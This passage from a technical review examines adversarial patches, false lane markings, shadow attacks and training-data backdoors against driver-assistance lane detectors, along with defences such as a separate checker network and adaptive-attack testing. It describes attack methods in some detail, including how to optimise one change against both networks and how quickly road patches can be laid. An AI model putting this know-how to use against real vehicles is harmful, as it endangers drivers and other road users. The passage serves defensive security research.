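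| UFLDv2 | Cropped CULane and generated | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Cropping alone had already brought most of the improvement for UFLDv2, a later version of UFLD, so the fairest measure of the generated images is the rise from 0.49 to 0.65. With SCNN, adding cropped images to the generated ones made the network's predictions so conservative that it missed 84% of the lines. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the cropped images, which did not represent the new view well. The opposite results for the two networks make it hard to recommend a general recipe.

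These are large gains, but they come from adapting the networks to a new viewpoint, and the test included no patches or false lines. The experiment is more useful as a warning about labels. One of the two inpainting models, based on Stable Diffusion, often produced artefacts such as nonexistent lane markings, even though it was instructed to avoid markings. The labels came from the original CULane lines, so an invented marking would have been an unlabelled false line. In other images, the model could paint asphalt over the continuation of a real line, creating an occlusion. A developer who doesn't inspect the output can't control which rule the network learns. The other model, LaMa, rarely invented lines and took a few hundred milliseconds per image, compared with about 35 seconds for the Stable Diffusion model.

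### From random dirt to optimised patches

No published experiment appears to have trained a lane detector on synthetic dirt or false lines and then tested it against optimised patches. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* comes closest, but it uses false lines to train its checking network and leaves the detector unchanged.

*AutoDRIVE* (2022) states that adding four dark quadrilaterals at random to the lower third of some training images made its network resistant to stray marks, creases and folds. But the network drove a small-scale car and was not a lane detector, and the marks were accidental rather than adversarial.

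There is a mathematical reason to expect little protection from random dirt. Suppose a patch covers *N* pixels, each with the same sensitivity *g*, and changes each by an amount *c*. An optimised pattern picks the harmful direction for every pixel, so by the approximation for small changes it raises the loss by *cgN*. In a random pattern most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the loss is only *cg*√*N*. The ratio between the two is

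$$\frac{cgN}{cg\sqrt{N}}=\sqrt{N},$$

or 100 for a patch of 10,000 pixels. Real dirt comes in blotches, and the dirty road patch has limits on its colour and brightness, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, a network could train on thousands of random stains without meeting one as harmful as an optimised patch. Rao and colleagues' image classifiers fit this picture, since training on random patterns gave them little protection against a new attack.

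Augmentation may work better for false markings, because a drawn line has only a few adjustable features and random examples can cover most of the possibilities. Jing and colleagues' search for the best sticker used just eight numbers. If each had five settings, there would be 5<sup>8</sup> = 390,625 combinations, and a renderer could produce them all.

The same reasoning applies to false lines made of light. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes objects on private land, shaped to let sunlight through, that cast bright strips resembling lane markings onto the road. The attack made a real car with a Comma 3X driver-assistance device leave its lane, and participants in a study failed to notice it 83.6% of the time. Filters such as blurring and compression gave limited protection, while tracking the lines over time blocked 58.5 to 68.0% of the false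 lines. The strips look much like the railing shadows in LanEvil++, but an attacker can choose where they fall. Training on randomly placed strips of light would be a simple defence to test, if the test includes strips positioned to mislead the trained network.

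## Training a separate network to reject false lanes

Training one detector both to complete hidden lines and to reject false ones can create a conflict between the two goals. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Henry Xu, An Ju and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, leave the lane detector unchanged. They train a separate, much smaller network, the checker, to classify each detected line as real or false.

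The checker is meant to remove false lane lines and does not try to recover the true ones, because false lines were the main concern. If an attack erases the lane lines, the system has nothing to follow and can raise an alarm, but a convincing false line gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### Cutting out and straightening a line

A lane line can lean or bend either way in the camera image. Straightening the road around it removes most of this variation, so a very small network can classify the line.

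The software fits a cubic curve to the points the detector reports. At each point **p**<sub>t</sub> on the curve, it calculates the slope and takes a short row of pixels across the curve. It then stacks the rows into a new image:

$$S(t,u)=\mathbf{I}(\mathbf{p}_t+u\,\mathbf{n}_t),$$

where **n**<sub>t</sub> is the direction at right angles to the curve and *u* is the distance from it. However much a real line bends, it becomes an upright stripe in the middle of *S*. If the reported curve runs over bare road, the strip shows mostly asphalt. Xu and colleagues also tried converting the image to a fixed bird's-eye view first, but this helped little.

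The software resizes each strip to 128 by 40 pixels and passes it to the checker, which has two convolutional layers and one linear layer. Given the filter sizes, each output of the second layer depends on a separate square of 9 by 9 pixels, and the linear layer combines the outputs from 56 squares into one score. A purely linear checker missed 88 to 97% of the false lines in the main attacks, so the convolutional layers are necessary.

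### Synthetic false lines and unequal errors

The real lines for training come from TuSimple's labels. The false ones are curves that start on a real line and veer away from it with distance. False examples far outnumber real ones because each image has only a few real lines but can supply any number of false ones. Many of the false ones are easy to recognise.

Focal loss keeps these easy examples from dominating the training. Together with unequal weights for the two kinds of error, the loss for one strip can be written as

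$$\ell=-w\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

Here *p* is the probability the checker gives to the correct class. With γ = 2, a common setting, a strip with *p* = 0.9 contributes 1% of its ordinary loss, while one with *p* = 0.5 contributes 25%. The weight *w* is larger for false lines, because accepting a false line is more dangerous than rejecting a real one.

The team also used adversarial training on the checker. This takes far less computation than adversarial training of the detector, because the checker has only three layers and processes strips of 5,120 pixels instead of the full camera image of 147,456. If a new attack appears, a developer can generate false lines that resemble it and retrain only the checker.

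### The test on LaneNet

Xu and colleagues tested the checker with LaneNet, a segmentation network trained on TuSimple. For each test image, they chose a false lane map and used PGD to push LaneNet's output towards it. One attack could change every pixel in the image by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. A second could change the pixels in a 100 by 100 square by any amount, like a patch stuck to the lens. The third used a square that shrank with distance, like a patch on the road measuring about 0.9 by 0.9 metres.

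They measured the attacker's control by the overlap between the lines LaneNet detected and the false map, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the checker, the whole-image attack reached 0.72. It removed all the real lines from LaneNet's output, which matched the false map more closely than it normally matched real lanes. The fixed patch reached only 0.21 and the distance-scaled patch 0.08, because each changed the output only near itself.

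The team set the threshold so that the checker rejected 5% of the real lines in a validation set. The table gives the results on the test images, first for attacks on the detector alone and then for attacks on both networks.

| Attack | Target | Real lines rejected | False lines missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Detector | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Whole image | Both | 4.3% | 9.8% |
| Fixed patch | Detector | 3.9% | 0.5% |
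| Fixed patch | Both | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Distance-scaled patch | Detector | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Distance-scaled patch | Both | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Even an attacker who could alter the whole image and knew about the checker regained only about 6% of the attack success lost to it. The checker took about 3 milliseconds per image, which lowered the speed from 29.8 to 27 frames per second on one graphics card. The same delay would lower LaneNet's originally published speed from 52.6 to 45.5 frames per second.

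The patch results are less impressive than they look. The patches could not create a complete false lane, so Xu and colleagues cut the strips along the line the attacker had wanted instead of the line LaneNet reported. Such a strip would be mostly bare road, which is easy to reject. A real patch might bend a true line for only a short stretch, leaving ordinary paint in the rest of the strip. The experiment doesn't show how often the checker would reject a strip like that.

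### An attack in two stages

The attack on both networks runs in two stages:

1. PGD changes the camera image until LaneNet reports the chosen false line.
2. The software cuts out and straightens the strip along that line. PGD then changes the strip until the checker accepts it as real, and the software copies these changes back into the camera image.

Xu and colleagues split the attack because they could not pass gradients through the straightening step. The second stage therefore runs without information about how its changes affect LaneNet, and may undo part of the first stage's effect.

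Two results suggest that this happened. When the team repeated the two stages up to four times, the share of false lines the checker missed fell to 4.4%, although a well-designed attack should not get weaker with more computation. Also, after the checker removed the lines it rejected, the average overlap was 0.031 for the attack on LaneNet alone and 0.046 for the attack on both networks. Dividing these by the shares of false lines missed gives a rough overlap of 0.79 and 0.47 for the lines the checker accepted. The attack on both networks got more false lines accepted, but they probably matched the attacker's plan less well.

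A stronger attack seems possible. The attacker chooses the false line in advance, so the software could fix the curve *c* at the start and optimise one change δ against both networks:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{I}+\delta),\mathbf{loc}_{\text{false}}\big)+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{check}}\big(S_c(\mathbf{I}+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is small when the detector reports the false line, and the second is small when the checker accepts it. μ sets the balance between them. With the curve fixed, straightening only rearranges and interpolates pixels, so gradients can pass through it. Xu and colleagues suggest designing a differentiable attack as future work. Until someone tests one, the miss rates for attacks on both networks are better read as lower estimates.

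### The effect of the threshold

A stricter threshold on the checker's score catches more false lines but also rejects more real ones. The next table gives the share of false lines missed at four settings. The last three columns are for attacks on both networks.

| Real lines rejected | Whole image, detector only | Whole image, both | Fixed patch, both | Distance-scaled patch, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
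| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The earlier threshold, which came from the validation set, rejected only 4.3% of real lines on the test images. With a threshold that rejects 5% of them, the figure for the whole-image attack on both networks falls from 9.8% to 8.2%.

The choice matters because a car checks so many lines. At 20 frames per second and two lines per frame, a 5% rejection rate means an average of two wrongly rejected lines every second. A 1% rate reduces that to one every 2.5 seconds but lets through about half of the whole-image attacks on both networks. The wrong rejections would probably occur several frames in a row, since a worn line still looks worn in the next frame.

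A system could react only when the checker rejects the same line in several consecutive frames. This would also suit road patches, which have to mislead the detector for many frames. But Xu and colleagues tested separate images, and their miss rates can't simply be multiplied from frame to frame, because a patch that gets past the checker once may well do so again a moment later.

### What the checker leaves unsolved

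After a checker removes a false line, the car still needs a path to follow. LaneNet no longer detected the true lines after the whole-image attack, so even a perfect checker would have left the car with no lines to follow. Xu and colleagues leave open which response is safest.

Control can be handed to the driver, but the driver needs time to react. In the OpenPilot simulations by Chen and colleagues, a driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of the accidents caused by false steering curvature, and one with a reaction time of 1 second prevented 77.5%. The simulated driver began to react only after a lane-departure warning or when the car came within half a metre of a line. A checker could warn the driver as soon as the false line appeared, though nobody has measured how many accidents this would prevent.

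Automatic braking after an alarm could make it harder for the driver to avoid an accident. When Chen and colleagues falsified both the steering curvature and the distance to the car ahead, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and limits on the control commands reduced the share prevented to 50–52%, mainly because the braking overrode the driver's steering.

The size of the patches is another limitation. The distance-scaled patch covered less than 1% of the area of the dirty road patches in the main OpenPilot tests, so the attacker could change only part of the strip that the checker classified. A patch across the full lane would let the attacker control nearly all of that strip for many metres, much like the whole-image attack. The higher miss rates for that attack are therefore probably the better guide. However, a single printed pattern would have to mislead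 both networks throughout the car's approach.

Fake markings may be even harder for the checker to reject. Its synthetic false lines mostly run over bare road, so it can learn to reject strips without paint, but a strip cut along a painted fake contains paint. The sunlight attack in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* presents the same difficulty. In the paper's road test, the bright strips were about 14 centimetres wide and the painted lines 16, so the two could look much alike after straightening. A developer could add drawn lines and strips of light to the checker's false examples, but the checker would then have to distinguish them from real paint, and a narrow strip of road contains little information for doing so.

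The checker can also make the opposite error and reject real lines that have no visible paint. A detector trained on CULane, whose labels include such lines, would report them correctly, but a checker trained on TuSimple would receive only a strip of bare asphalt or the side of a car and would tend to reject them. The conflict between completing lines and rejecting them would then be between the two networks instead of within one.

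The design should work with any detector that reports lane positions, but Xu and colleagues tested it only with LaneNet. The checker also learns from real lines whose labels sit exactly on the paint. A less precise detector might report a real line slightly to one side, which would leave the stripe off-center in the strip, and the checker could then reject the line.

### Later work on checking outputs

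No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with another lane detector or a stronger attack. *SoK* (2022), a systematic review of AI security in autonomous driving, lists lane detection among the components without an effective defence, and its table of nine defences omits the Berkeley checker. Six of the nine also look for inconsistencies, and two of those six use trained models to test whether the objects a camera detects fit the surrounding scene. Only three of the eight papers behind the table tested an attacker who knew the defence. Xu and colleagues did test one, although their two-stage attack had weaknesses.

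*Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (2022) applies the same idea to vehicle detection. It describes a checker that runs beside MonoRUn, a network that estimates the position and orientation of objects from a camera image. The checker is meant to catch "ghost" objects, which can make a car brake for no reason.

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites the Berkeley paper only for its attacks. Its own attack corrupts the training data instead of the camera image. After the researchers altered at most 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images and their labels, two traffic cones in a particular arrangement rotated the detected lane direction by an average of 18 to 26 degrees, depending on the network.

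Such a detector reports lines where the road has no paint, which is the kind of error the checker learns to find. Han and colleagues tried removing parts of the network and filtering the images, but neither worked. They did not try a checker. The checker would need training data from another source, because otherwise its training data would include the corrupted labels as examples of real lines.

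## Accuracy lost on ordinary roads

A hardened detector runs mostly on roads without patches, so even a small loss of clean accuracy affects every journey. The few results for lane detection are reassuring. Clean scores hardly changed in Bond and Lingg's experiment, and the abstract of *Securing the Lane* reports no loss of accuracy. In other vision tasks, however, adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, and for some tasks researchers have proved that this loss is unavoidable.

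### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an invented classification task. The label *y* is +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong cue, *x*<sub>1</sub>, matches the label with probability *p*, for example 95%. There are also *d* weak cues, each of which contains only a trace of the label:

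$$x_i=\eta y+n_i,\qquad n_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

In lane detection, the label might be whether a lane line passes through a certain spot. The strong cue would be a bright stripe of paint, and the weak cues would be faint patterns in the surrounding pixels.

One weak cue barely helps predict the label, but the average of 10,000 of them, with η = 0.03, gives the correct label 99.9% of the time, which is better than the strong cue. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the average. An attacker who can shift every cue by 2η, or 0.06, can make the weak cues point to the wrong label, and the classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift barely changes the strong cue, because its values are +1 and −1.

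No classifier can avoid this conflict. On clean data, the strong cue is wrong in 5% of cases and the weak cues correct it. Under attack, the strong cue is right in 95% of cases and the weak cues contradict it. The two situations look identical, so a classifier that trusts the strong cue in one must trust it in the other. Each percentage point of clean accuracy that it gives up can gain at most 95/5 = 19 points under attack. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

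$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean data is at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is 95% accurate both on clean data and under attack. More training data would not remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, because the task itself causes it.

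### Why lanes may be different

Bond and Lingg call this proof "a single and contrived example". The proof does require a strong cue that is sometimes wrong and weak cues that make up for it. On a road with fresh paint, the paint alone is probably enough to locate the lines, and human drivers find them without using faint pixel patterns. The argument is more convincing for worn markings, where a detector may need every available cue. Any loss of accuracy would probably appear there first, and an average over all roads could hide it.

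The attacker in the proof can also alter every cue, whereas a road patch alters only those it covers. If a patch covered 1,000 of the 10,000 weak cues, a classifier that ignored these and averaged the other 9,000 would still be right 99.8% of the time, however strong the patch. But it is difficult to identify which part of the image to ignore.

PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers, classifies each image many times with different parts covered and compares the answers. For some images, it can certify that no patch of a given size would change the correct result. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes training two traffic-sign classifiers to handle the covered images. The training raised the share of images certified against patches covering 2.4% of the image from 1.7% to 53.5% for one classifier and from 4.8% to 60.0%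 for the other. With the defence, accuracy on images without patches fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. That loss is small for the gain, but the method needs 666 forward passes per image, or more than 13,000 per second for a camera that records 20 frames per second.

The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on datasets of different sizes and found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained classifiers did worse than ordinary ones. Altered images help a network that has too few examples, but a network with plenty gains little from them and still has to stop relying on the weak cues.

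Bond and Lingg trained on only 3,082 images. CULane has 88,880 training images and a carmaker may have far more, so their good result may not hold for a production detector. Hardening the same network on 3,000, 30,000 and 88,880 CULane images would show whether accuracy on ordinary roads drops as the dataset grows.

Comparisons between networks not trained to resist attacks give mixed evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 classifiers of everyday photographs. On its fitted curve, the pixel change needed to fool a classifier falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. One suggested reason is that distinguishing similar classes, such as dog breeds, requires sensitivity to small differences.

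Lane detectors have no such classes to separate, and the results of Zhang and colleagues do not show the same trade-off between accuracy and resistance. LaneFormer, their most accurate network on undisturbed roads at 90.0%, lost 5.29 points to shadows, cracks and other natural disturbances. LaneATT lost about as much, 5.32 points, although its accuracy on undisturbed roads was only 78.9%. Networks with more layers tended to be both more accurate and more resistant. Natural disturbances are much milder than an optimised attack, though, so a trade-off could still appear against patches.

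### Fine-tuning on simulated roads

Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning on simulated roads changes a detector's score on real ones. They trained LaneATT separately on three datasets of real roads, TuSimple, CULane and LLAMAS, and then fine-tuned each copy on the 40,000 LanEvil++ training images. The table gives F1 scores in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Original training data | Real test images | Change | LanEvil++ test images | Change |
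|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 → 95.40 | −1.37 | 48.34 → 62.92 | +14.58 |
| CULane | 76.68 → 76.14 | −0.54 | 55.98 → 68.41 | +12.43 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 → 93.09 | −0.65 | 58.26 → 66.95 | +8.69 |

The fine-tuning images contained no disturbances or patches, so the drop in accuracy comes from training on simulated roads, not from adversarial training. Much of the gain on the LanEvil++ test probably also comes from adapting to the simulator's graphics. A developer who trains on patched images made in a simulator could see the same drop from the simulated scenes alone.

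Both losses are small in points, but on TuSimple the shortfall from 100% grew by 42%, from 3.23 to 4.60 points. On CULane, where the detector already made many more errors, the shortfall grew by only 2%.

Keeping real images in the training mixture would probably reduce the loss of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT on simulated images alone, it scored 91.56% on TuSimple. Further training on just 100 real images raised the score to 94.23%. On CULane, the same procedure raised the score from 69.32% to 73.98%.

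### How much one point matters

A one-point loss in an image score is a poor predictor of where the car will go. In the 2021 tests by Sato and Chen, LaneATT looked like the most robust of the four networks on TuSimple images. It had the highest accuracy on clean images (94%) and on images with a drawn line (78%), although SCNN was more accurate against the white-box patch (58%, compared with 51% for LaneATT). In the simulated highway drives described earlier, LaneATT was the most vulnerable network and PolyLaneNet was the least vulnerable, although PolyLaneNet's clean accuracy was only 72%. However, PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines, which suits highways because they are mostly straight.

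Sato and Chen later repeated the comparison on 100 one-second drives, measuring the car's largest distance from the lane centre. Each cell below gives the result before and after their extra training on ordinary drives.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Deviation without attack | Deviation with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% → 93% | 0.21 → 0.20 m | 0.48 → 0.52 m |
| UltraFast | 92% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.18 m | 0.58 → 0.62 m |
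| PolyLaneNet | 78% → 93% | 0.20 → 0.13 m | 0.38 → 0.54 m |
| LaneATT | 89% → 93% | 0.21 → 0.14 m | 0.72 → 0.71 m |

Before the extra training, PolyLaneNet's image score was 15 points below SCNN's, but it kept the car just as close to the centre. Afterwards both scored 93%, but SCNN's deviation from the centre was 7 centimetres larger than PolyLaneNet's. The image score therefore does not reliably predict how well a detector keeps the car centred.

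The table also shows a trade-off in lane detection itself, though not for every model. PolyLaneNet's deviation fell by 7 centimetres on ordinary roads but rose by 16 under attack. LaneATT's deviation on ordinary roads also fell by 7 centimetres, but the model didn't become more vulnerable to attack.

Sato and Chen also compared accuracy with deviation from one drive to the next. For each network, the correlation without an attack was between −0.57 and −0.65, meaning the car stayed closer to the centre on drives where accuracy was higher. This is evidence against their conclusion that improving the image score might even make driving worse. Image scores are therefore of some use for judging how one network copes with different ordinary roads, but they are nearly useless under attack, where the correlations were between −0.27 and 0.08.

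The effect of losing a percentage point of accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread over time. Suppose hardening makes a detector lose the lane in an extra 1% of frames. At 20 frames per second, that is 720 frames, or 36 seconds, in an hour of driving. Isolated bad frames would hardly change the car's path, but if all 720 came in a row on a bend with worn lane markings, the car would have no lane to follow for 36 seconds.

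Full driving simulations take too much computation to run throughout training, so Sato and Chen propose a substitute called per-frame simulated lateral deviation. It uses the lines detected in a single frame to steer the car for one step, then lets the car follow the true lane centre for the rest of *T* steps. The score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\max_{1\le t\le T}|L_t-C_t|,$$

where *L*<sub>t</sub> is the car's sideways position and *C*<sub>t</sub> is the lane centre. Its correlation with the deviation over the whole drive was 0.38 to 0.93 without an attack and 0.93 to 0.97 with one. A developer could use this score to check during hardening whether a drop in accuracy is likely to affect the steering.

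### False detections on attack-like texture

A network trained on too many patched objects can learn to treat the patch texture as a sign of an object, which leads to false detections. Clean tests miss these errors too, because ordinary test images don't contain that texture.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, measured this effect in object detection by testing person detectors on attack textures with no person present. The false positive rate was 46.9% after AT-Mix, the form of adversarial training they used for comparison, and 7.3% after their own method, InsCAT.

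InsCAT trains the network to represent a person covered in attack texture much like the same person without it, and to represent the texture alone differently. This removed the shortcut without weakening the defence. On rendered street scenes, average precision under attack was 82.3%, 11.1 points above the best competing method. In physical tests, the false positive rate was 1.8%.

A lane detector's training patches normally lie between two lane lines, so the detector might learn to treat a patch as a sign of a lane. It might then report lanes wherever dirt on the asphalt resembles a patch, including in a car park or at a crossroads. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* describes a test for object detectors that also puts patches at random places in the image, partly to expose overfitting. For lanes, a developer could paste patches into CULane's crossroads images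 and check whether false detections increase. Adding such images to the training data, labelled as having no lane lines, would discourage the detector from relying on patches this way.

### How common attacks must be for hardening to pay off

Whether a loss on ordinary roads is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. As an illustration, suppose that hardening adds failures on 0.5% of clean road stretches and prevents failures on 50% of attacked ones. If *a* is the share of stretches with an attack, *c* the added failure rate and *g* the prevented one, the two effects balance when

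$$(1-a)\,c=a\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{c}{c+g}=\frac{0.5}{50.5}\approx 1\%.$$

If 1,000 of 100,000 stretches of road were attacked, hardening would prevent 500 failures and cause 495. It would cause more failures than it prevented if attacks were rarer.

The traffic-sign results allow a similar calculation with measured numbers, using the original PatchCleanser as the baseline. Based on the gains in certified images, the training breaks even for the two classifiers when 1.1% and 4.2% of images contain a patch. This counts every uncertified image as a failure, as if the attacker always found a patch that worked. Against the patches used in the experiment, the training improved accuracy by only 8.1 and 11.1 points, which raises the break-even shares to about 7% and 18%. These patches targeted the undefended classifiers, so a stronger attack could make the training more worthwhile if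 the training still worked against it.

The calculation so far gives every failure the same weight, but an attacker can choose the place where leaving the lane does most harm, such as a bend with oncoming traffic. By Sato and colleagues' estimate, two people need only 5 to 10 seconds to lay each piece of an eight-piece road patch, so they could cover such a spot in 40 to 80 seconds. If a failure there does *w* times as much harm as an added failure on an ordinary road, the break-even share becomes

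$$a=\frac{c}{c+wg}.$$

With *w* = 10, the break-even share falls to about 0.1%, and with *w* = 100 to about 0.01%, or one stretch in 10,000. But hardening may also add failures in dangerous places, such as bends with worn markings. If those failures are as harmful as the attacks, *w* is 1 again and the break-even share returns to 1%.

Attacks could be much rarer. If one stretch in a million has a patch and *w* is 100, hardening is worthwhile only if it adds failures on less than about 0.005% of ordinary stretches. TuSimple's test set has 2,782 labelled frames, so a single additional failure is 0.036%. That is too few frames to show whether hardening meets that limit. A developer would need to compare the hardened and unhardened detectors on hundreds of thousands of ordinary stretches.

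## Attackers who optimise new patches against the hardened detector

An attacker who learns that a carmaker has hardened its lane detector can optimise a new patch against the hardened network. Tests that use only old patches don't cover this attack, so they can make a defence look strong even if the detector is just as sensitive to patches as before.

The approximation for small changes shows how. Suppose a patch covers *N* pixels, each with sensitivity *g*, and may change each of them by *c*. The original attack picked the harmful direction for every pixel. After hardening, a share *a* of those directions are still harmful, while the rest now reduce the loss. The old patch and a new one then raise the loss by

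$$cgN(2a-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad cgN.$$

With *a* = 60%, the old patch has a fifth of the effect of a new one, although *g* has not fallen at all.

### What a sound test includes

Researchers who design a new attack to test a defence can still make that attack too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences. Nearly all the original papers had tested an attacker who knew the defence, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen with well-known techniques. Most of the defended networks were no more accurate under attack than undefended ones. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

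For a hardened lane detector, their advice leads to a test along these lines:

1. Finish the defence, then give the attacker the weights, the code and the training recipe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, so any later change to the detector calls for a new attack.
2. Optimise new patches from several starting patterns, such as noise, photographs of dirt and the patches that worked before. Continue until more iterations stop helping.
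3. Try several losses, for instance one that bends the path left, one that bends it right and one that erases the lines.
4. Attack everything between the camera and the steering, including any filter, checker or tracking over time.
5. Repeat the attack with larger and brighter patches than the training used.
6. Count a road as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

Scoring each road by the most successful attack on it can greatly change the result. If one attack succeeds on half of the roads and another succeeds on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the better patch for each road succeeds on all of them.

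The choice of loss matters because a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack, a property that Tramèr and colleagues call consistency. The ordinary lane loss is not consistent because it also rises with errors in neighbouring lanes.

Where part of the pipeline has no usable gradient, the attack can run the real component forwards and substitute a similar, smooth function when it calculates the gradient. For a filter that removes noise, a function that returns its input unchanged often works as the substitute. If the defence adds random changes, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

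A gradient attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where harmful changes exist but the gradients no longer point towards them. One of the thirteen defences masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest values in each layer and set the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image could change which values were kept and make the output jump. In a lane detector, masking is likely if the attack still fails when the patch may fill the whole lane at any brightness, or if a search without gradients, like the one that placed the stickers for the Tesla, beats the white-box attack.

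### The share of attack success regained

Studies use different failure criteria, so their success rates are hard to compare directly. One way round this is to calculate how much of the attack success lost to the defence comes back after fresh optimisation:

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{re-optimised}}-s_{\text{static}}}{s_{\text{undefended}}-s_{\text{static}}}.$$

Each *s* is an attack success rate. If *R* is 0, the attacker gained nothing from the new optimisation. If *R* is 1, the new patch works as well as the old one did on the undefended detector, and if it is above 1, hardening has made the detector more vulnerable. The rates still matter, because a defence that lowers success from 60% to 58% could have an *R* of 0 and be useless.

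The lane checker in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* is the one lane defence with published figures for all three rates. Without the checker every false line gets through, so the undefended rate is 100%. For whole-image attacks at the main threshold,

$$R=\frac{9.8-3.9}{100-3.9}\approx 6\%.$$

If the checker is allowed to reject only 1% of real lines, the miss rates are 16.0% and 49.6%, and the attacker regains 40%. The attacker regains 15% when the limit is 2% and 2% when it is 10%. How well the checker withstands an informed attacker therefore depends heavily on how many false alarms the carmaker accepts. The two-stage attack was probably not the strongest possible, so all these figures are lower estimates.

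Other lane studies either attacked a different kind of defence or did not report a fresh attack.

| Study | Training | New attack on the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Bond and Lingg | Detector trained on faint changes | Yes, with faint changes |
| Xu and colleagues | Separate checker trained on false lines | Yes, with faint changes and small patches |
| Sato and Chen | Four detectors trained further on ordinary drives | Yes, with dirty road patches |
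| *Securing the Lane* | Four detectors, adversarial training | Not stated in the abstract |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two detectors trained on natural distractions | No, tested on natural disturbances |

Sato and Chen did not test a defence, but their experiment shows that it is practical to test a detector with patches optimised against it. No published study appears to have done this for detectors trained to resist such patches.

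### A patch-trained detector attacked again

*IPG* reports a closely comparable experiment in object detection, using patches that make YOLOv5, a widely used detector, miss objects. The researchers pasted patches from a fixed pool of 50 into training photographs and kept half of the training data clean. They tested the hardened detector on the same patches, then ran the attack again on the hardened detector. They measured the attack success rate as the share of objects the detector missed.

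| Detector and patches | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 52.5% | 62.1% |
| Hardened detector, training patches | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Hardened detector, new patches | 17.8% | 58.8% |

By the formula, the attacker regained 93% of the lost success. A developer who tested only the old patches would have reported that hardening cut attack success by almost three-quarters, although it cut the success of new patches by only 3 percentage points.

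The noise column suggests that the training made the detector better at coping with covered objects but did little about optimised patterns. The patches covered a quarter or more of the image, so even random noise hid about half of the objects from the original detector, and the optimised pattern added only 10 points. After hardening, noise did much less harm, but a newly optimised pattern added 41 points. The paper's conclusion that the training "significantly improves" the detector's inherent robustness is a generous reading of the last row.

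The 93% is less certain because the hardened detector's average precision was higher with the training patches in place (75.5%) than on clean images (46.8%). Covering part of an image should not make its objects easier to find, so the two tests probably used different images, perhaps including some from training. If so, the static success rate may be too low and the share regained too high. The small difference between 62.1% and 58.8% doesn't depend on the static rate.

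The experiment also shows how little computing time a new attack can take. A conventional patch took 49 hours on one graphics card. The incremental method made 25 patches in 113 hours, about four and a half hours each, though their success rate was slightly lower. The paper presents this speed as a benefit for defenders, but attackers can use the same method.

The fixed pool may be much of the problem, since training on patches that changed with the network helped the detectors of Metzen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues against new attacks. The result in *IPG* is therefore a reason for caution about one method that needs little computing power, though it is the method a lane developer short of computing power would be most tempted to use.

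### Segmentation networks under stronger attacks

Many lane detectors are segmentation networks, and researchers have repeatedly overestimated how robust such networks are. Croce and colleagues attacked several segmentation networks with three losses they designed. One excludes pixels that the network already misclassifies, another does the same but gives rare classes more weight, and the third gives a pixel less weight as its prediction becomes more wrong. For each image, they kept the attack that did the most damage.

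The table shows the share of pixels that networks labelled correctly in a set of everyday photographs. CosPGD, like SegPGD, is an earlier attack designed for segmentation. Every attack had the same number of steps per run. The bound is in brightness levels out of 255.

| Training | Bound | Clean | CosPGD | SegPGD | Three losses combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.4% | 17.2% | 12.9% | 4.9% |
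| DDC-AT, an earlier adversarial training method | 2 | 92.8% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Croce and colleagues' adversarial training | 8 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| Croce and colleagues' adversarial training | 12 | 92.7% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

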